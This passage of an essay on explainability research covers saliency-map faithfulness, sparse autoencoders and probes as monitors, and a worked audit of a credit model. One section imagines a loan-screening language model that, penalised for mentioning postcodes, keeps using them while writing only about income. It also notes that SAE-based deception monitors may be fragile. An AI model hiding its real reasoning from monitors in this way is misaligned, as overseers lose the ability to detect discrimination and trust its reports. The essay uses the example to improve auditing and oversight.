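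More robustness is therefore not always better, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should not reward models for being more robust than the ideal classifier.

They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the diffusion model. Nobody has the ideal classifier's gradients, so they substituted the gradient of log p(x|y), which Srinivas and Fleuret had warned against confusing with the decision rule. They got more direct evidence by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. The standard network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

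*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), a paper by other researchers, uses this account to justify choosing robust networks when generating counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for a model to classify it differently.

### Maps that look right

Perceptually aligned gradients look right to people, but that does not make them faithful. In a related 2023 paper, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues split attributions for handwritten digits into the part along the surface of realistic images and the part off it. Participants in a user study judged the part along the surface to be better aligned with human perception in all 580 comparisons. But Bordt and colleagues state that they do not claim the gradients of existing models are good explanations.

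Saliency maps can make people trust a model's classifications more even when the model is less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate saliency maps without knowing which model had produced them. Their agreement that the explanation made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, but the adversarially trained networks were about ten points less accurate on both of the study's datasets.

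Faithfulness improved much less than trust. On a pixel-removal test where higher is better, the score for plain gradients rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing images, and stayed at 0.13 on a set of ImageNet photos. Adversarial training made the maps steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, but the maps changed more relative to changes in the model's output. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training reduced this problem.

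A proof from October 2026 helps explain why robust networks produce such clean maps. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer. They proved that although many ideal classifiers can be equally accurate, a variant of adversarial training yields one that balances small gradients against low complexity. The result holds in the limit of unlimited data and neurons and very weak attacks. It supports Srinivas's view that training can narrow the range of gradients compatible with the same behaviour.

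The same work gives a reason to distrust clean-looking maps, because how clean a map looks depends partly on which attack the developer chose for training. The usual attack can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Training against it penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours maps with few bright pixels. When Lunk and colleagues instead limited the overall length of the change, one of their measures of sparsity did not increase.

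### Explanations with a known right answer

A stricter test uses images in which the researcher knows which part matters. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, placed at random. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, so they were using the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

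This failure, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, occurs when the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. It disappeared when they always put the digit at the top. They also proved, for a simplified version of the data, that a very wide ordinary network can have equally large gradients everywhere a signal might appear.

They found a similar pattern in ordinary photographs. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, then trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. For robust networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. The gradients of small standard networks did pass this test on photographs of house numbers, but overall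 this independent work supports Srinivas's claim that robustness matters. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still found substantial leakage on BlockMNIST in an accurate standard network, using integrated gradients.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, defined what makes an attribution correct. They split each input into a signal, which carries all the information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. The correct attribution is the smallest set of pixels that can serve as the signal, with the remaining pixels as the distractor. In a photograph of a camel, the signal includes the animal, and also the sand if camels in the dataset tend to stand on sand, while the sky is part of the distractor.

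One could check whether a model ignores the sky by painting it grey. But the model has never seen a grey sky like that, and its prediction may change even if the sky was irrelevant. Bhalla and colleagues therefore adapt the model so that erasing distractors doesn't disturb it. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), starts with a copy of the original model and a mask that keeps every pixel. It then repeats two steps:

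1. Shrink the mask for each image while keeping the copy's output nearly the same.
2. Adjust the copy so that its output on the masked image matches its output on the full image, and its output on the full image matches the original model's.

They proved that this kind of erasure recovers the correct pixels if the model is Bayes-optimal and robust to erasing distractors, and if the signal is not redundant. If the hump and the sand were each enough to identify the camel, a model could rely on either one, and the smallest sufficient mask would leave out the other. The definition also describes the data, not the model, so an imperfect model may use only part of the signal.

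In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues added a barely visible patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled "normal". The model learned to rely on the patch alone, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. They measured how closely each method's explanations overlapped with the true patch, with 1 being a perfect match. DiET scored 0.821, FullGrad 0.528, SmoothGrad 0.045 and plain gradients 0.017. On a harder version of the handwritten digits, even DiET scored only 0.461, compared with 0.389 for FullGrad.

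One objection to DiET, and to robust training in general, is that they explain a different model from the one the user asked about. Bhalla and colleagues answer that the tuned model gave the same prediction as the original on at least 99.5% of images in each of their three datasets. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because models can make the same predictions and still have different gradients. In the X-ray experiment, moving the patches gave separate evidence about the original model, but users would rarely have such evidence.

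The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the robust model itself. The remaining drawback is lost accuracy, which varies widely. Low-curvature training reduced accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point on CIFAR-100, while adversarial training in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments reduced it by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 25 on the ImageNet photos.

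## What follows for auditing, monitoring and regulation

Anyone who relies on an explanation to check an AI system first needs a way to check the explanation. In their position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field cannot yet offer one, because researchers have built methods before agreeing on what those methods should achieve. They criticize methods that promise to help users, and they exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding. They don't ask for a halt to new methods.

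### Two surveys

For their first survey, they had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. The questions covered what a paper claims, not whether the claim is true. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined their objective, and 11% included a user study.

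The researchers answered a random sample of 25 of these questions by hand and agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%). If the error rate is 12%, the true share of papers with new methods would be between 65% and 89%. The two 11% figures could be anywhere from zero to 23%, but even at 23%, most papers would lack definitions and user studies.

The choice of papers is a bigger problem. The position paper criticises post hoc explanations, but Gemini classed only about a quarter of the surveyed papers as primarily about them and about half as primarily about models that are interpretable by design. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are more common.

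The second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods. Three named compliance with regulations as a goal, while 20 wanted to increase trust. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not tested whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

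People who cannot check an explanation will struggle to judge whether it helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The sample also provides little evidence about regulation, since 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia and none worked for a government agency. Srinivas's own post is more sceptical than the paper. He writes that researchers derive value from these tools "(if they do at all) through ad-hoc means".

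### Four challenges and a checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has to settle what counts as an explanation, which properties it must have, how to evaluate it, and how someone can act on it. They give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

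Different properties of an explanation matter for different uses. The paper suggests prioritising robustness for regulatory auditing and computational efficiency for interactive debugging. This is its most direct advice about regulation, but only a passing example. The paper also recommends that researchers treat the value of a property such as stability as a hypothesis and test it on a specific task. By that standard, someone still has to show that robust explanations help auditors find more problems.

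The paper ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers:

| Item | What passes | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise objective | A circular or missing one |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment could refute the claim | The authors assert the claim without evidence |
| Faithfulness | A test that fits the stated objective | A picture offered as proof |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | A vague benefit, such as more trust |
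| Evaluation in context | Trials with the intended users | Synthetic scores alone |

An auditor could ask the same questions of a company that sells an explanation tool. Srinivas does not expect every paper to meet all five and admits that his own don't. He is stricter about the second item, and advises authors to consider removing claims that are hard to falsify.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that current methods are too flawed to build theory on. They reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. They answer that shared principles prevent wasted effort, but they offer no evidence that settling definitions first would produce useful tools faster.

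In deep learning, working methods came before theory. Their best reply is that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, and explanation research has nothing comparable. The second survey supports this, since many respondents felt that the explanations helped them but could not check whether they were right.

Srinivas hopes the field will find a shared challenge like ImageNet, which gave computer vision a common measure of progress. The position paper lists this as an open question, but it does not advocate a universal benchmark for evaluations with people, because tasks and users differ. Task-specific evaluation looks more useful for regulators, because a tool could score well on a general benchmark and still fail to detect discrimination in lending.

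### Tools that read a model's internals

Some researchers hope to monitor language models by reading their internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents that activity as a few active "concepts" from a large dictionary. If one concept stood for deception, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever that concept became active. But people or language models have to label the concepts after training, so the alarm's reliability would depend on the label's accuracy.

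Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested such labels by acting on them. If a concept really stands for yoga, strengthening it should make the model write about yoga. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Translate the model's internal activity into readable features.
2. Raise the chosen feature until it dominates the others.
3. Translate the result back into internal activity and let the model continue writing.

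They compared SAEs with three other tools. The logit lens translates activity at an inner layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept. The researchers also tried steering vectors and simply prompting the model to discuss the topic.

Srinivas and his colleagues tested four models, from GPT2-small to Llama3-8b, on ten topics such as chess, coffee and San Francisco, using 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.94 with human ratings.

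The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, both while keeping coherence within one point of its usual level. SAEs, probes and steering vectors generally did worse and needed larger changes to the model's activity. Prompting balanced success and coherence better than any of the interpretability tools. On three harder targets (religious references, gendered language and French), none of these tools worked consistently across models and targets.

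The probes identified their topics with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, yet steered the models poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes learned coincidental patterns in the data. A monitor built on such a probe could pass its tests and then fail on new text. But a monitor only has to detect, so poor steering does not prove that a tool would fail as one.

They blame the SAEs' results mainly on bad labels. A feature labelled as references to coffee, for example, sometimes stood for beans. *AxBench* (2025), a separate benchmark, also found that simple baselines steered better than SAEs. Later work supports the explanation about labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features using the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. The SAEs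 then came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting.

Their method kept only the 50 best-scoring pairs of features and labels that passed their filters, so it shows that some features have accurate labels. But a safety monitor needs an accurate label for one particular concept, which may not be among them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual way of choosing features is also poor, since some random selections from the top-ranked candidates steered better than the standard choice.

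In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some random, untrained parts scored only 3–8% lower than fully trained ones on a test of detecting concepts from five features. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE concepts are fragile and might be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight without further processing.

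Srinivas is more positive about SpLiCE, a 2024 tool he developed with Usha Bhalla, Alex Oesterling and others. It describes the internal representations of CLIP, a model that links images and text, as combinations of a few meaningful concepts. On his website, Srinivas says this enables "dataset analysis and model editing". He doesn't mention auditing there, but an auditor could use SpLiCE to check for skewed training data, such as photographs of doctors that mostly show men.

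### Training models to reason readably

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check this chain of thought for problems. In a footnote to his post on multiplicity, Srinivas notes with approval that developers have begun training models to make these chains easier to monitor. This fits his wider advice to train models for interpretability.

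Such training may make the reasoning less honest. Suppose a bank's language model screens loan applications and counts certain postcodes against applicants. The developers penalise it whenever its written reasoning mentions a postcode. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring postcodes, or by continuing to use them and writing only about income. If the developers score only the text, they reward both behaviours equally.

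This is a version of Srinivas's multiplicity problem. The chain of thought is an output, and training on outputs does not determine how that text relates to the computation behind the answer. A better approach would reward agreement between the text and the computation. The developers could change the postcode, see whether the answer changes, and, if it does, reward the model for mentioning the postcode.

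Srinivas does not distinguish between these kinds of training in the footnote. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that researchers use several incompatible notions of faithfulness for chains of thought, so a model rewarded for passing one test could still fail another.

### What he has said about law

Srinivas has said very little about law. His CV lists a March 2024 talk at Tufts University, "Introduction to Machine Learning and Contestability", but gives only the title. Contestability is the ability to challenge an automated decision. Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues, who held a workshop on the subject in January 2024, write that it requires meaningful explanations but also more than that. The organisers listed for the 2023 and 2024 Regulatable ML workshops, on machine learning and regulation, include some of Srinivas's co-authors but not him.

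Srinivas comes closest to discussing regulation in a joint paper, *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023). They start from the "Right to Explanation", which they describe as a principle that lets people request explanations they can act on. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that low salary was the main reason. The applicant raises their income, but by then the lender has retrained the model and credit score matters most. They take the right as given and study the engineering problem, without proposing what the law should require.

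### A credit model under audit

The following case is an inference from Srinivas's results, not a procedure he has proposed. Suppose a regulator wants to know how much debt counts against loan applicants. The lender sends a saliency map, here an application form with each entry shaded by its attribution. Income is shaded dark and debt is unshaded.

The regulator should ask which output the map explains. In the loan model from the first section, the repay score was 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 1, and the default score was 0.5 × debt − 1. The lender could add 1 × debt to both:

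- repay score = 0.5 × income + 1
- default score = 1.5 × debt − 1

An applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 2 now gets logits of 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 0. The probability of repayment is still 88%, and every other applicant's probability is also unchanged. But the repay score no longer depends on debt, so a gradient map of that score doesn't show debt. The regulator should ask for a map of the probability or of the difference between the two logits, either of which would show debt.

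The regulator should also ask which method produced the map and how that method changed the inputs, because a lender can influence the answer through its choice of method. The regulator therefore needs enough access to the model to run its own tests on realistic applications. It can answer the question without a map by adding $10,000 of debt to this applicant's file, which lowers the probability to 62%. Moshkovitz and colleagues leave open whether validating a model requires explanations.

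If the lender uses explanations to advise rejected applicants, the regulator should also ask whether the reasons survive retraining. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, a paper Srinivas co-wrote, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets and changed only the random starting weights. They then measured how often two networks gave the same five top features, with the same signs, for the same person. On the four credit datasets, the average results were:

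| Dataset | Features | SmoothGrad | DeepSHAP | SmoothGrad, averaging four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 23 | 6% | 18% | 25% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 11% | 9% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 29% | 4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 39% | 75% |

DeepSHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks. The last column shows the remedy Ley and colleagues propose, combining the outputs of several networks. They left out two common training techniques that might have made the networks more alike, so lenders may see less disagreement in practice.

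Each explanation may correctly describe its own network, so this disagreement does not make any of them wrong. An applicant who asks why the current model refused them needs an explanation of that model only, but one who plans to reapply next year needs reasons that will still hold after the lender retrains it.

Meyer and colleagues studied how training affects this. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be a network's weights before and after the lender updates it on new data. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that

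‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d / γ) + C

Here L measures how sensitive the original model is to small input changes, d is the distance between the old and new data, C is a small constant, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Quadrupling γ halves the square-root term. They also showed that smaller changes in the weights limit how much the gradients can change, and that smooth units help, although they proved the latter only for networks with one hidden layer.

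In one experiment, researchers added slight noise to the home-equity data and retrained the network from the same starting weights. The top five features and their signs stayed the same for 90% of applicants with SmoothGrad, 9% with KernelSHAP, 7% with LIME and 1% with plain gradients. For SmoothGrad, Ley and colleagues found only 6% on the same dataset with new starting weights. The two papers used different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a lender could easily pick the more flattering test, so the regulator should ask for the results of both.

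If the reasons change often, the regulator could ask the lender to train the model differently. Meyer and colleagues recommend using smooth units, applying as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and fine-tuning the existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Robust training may also help, as long as the lender deploys the robust model itself and reports how much accuracy was lost.

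The regulator should also ask why the lender needs a neural network. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer models that people can read directly where feasible, and a scorecard may well be feasible for an application form with a couple of dozen entries. Several scorecards may fit the data equally well and lead to different reasons, but whichever one the lender uses shows the exact rule being applied.
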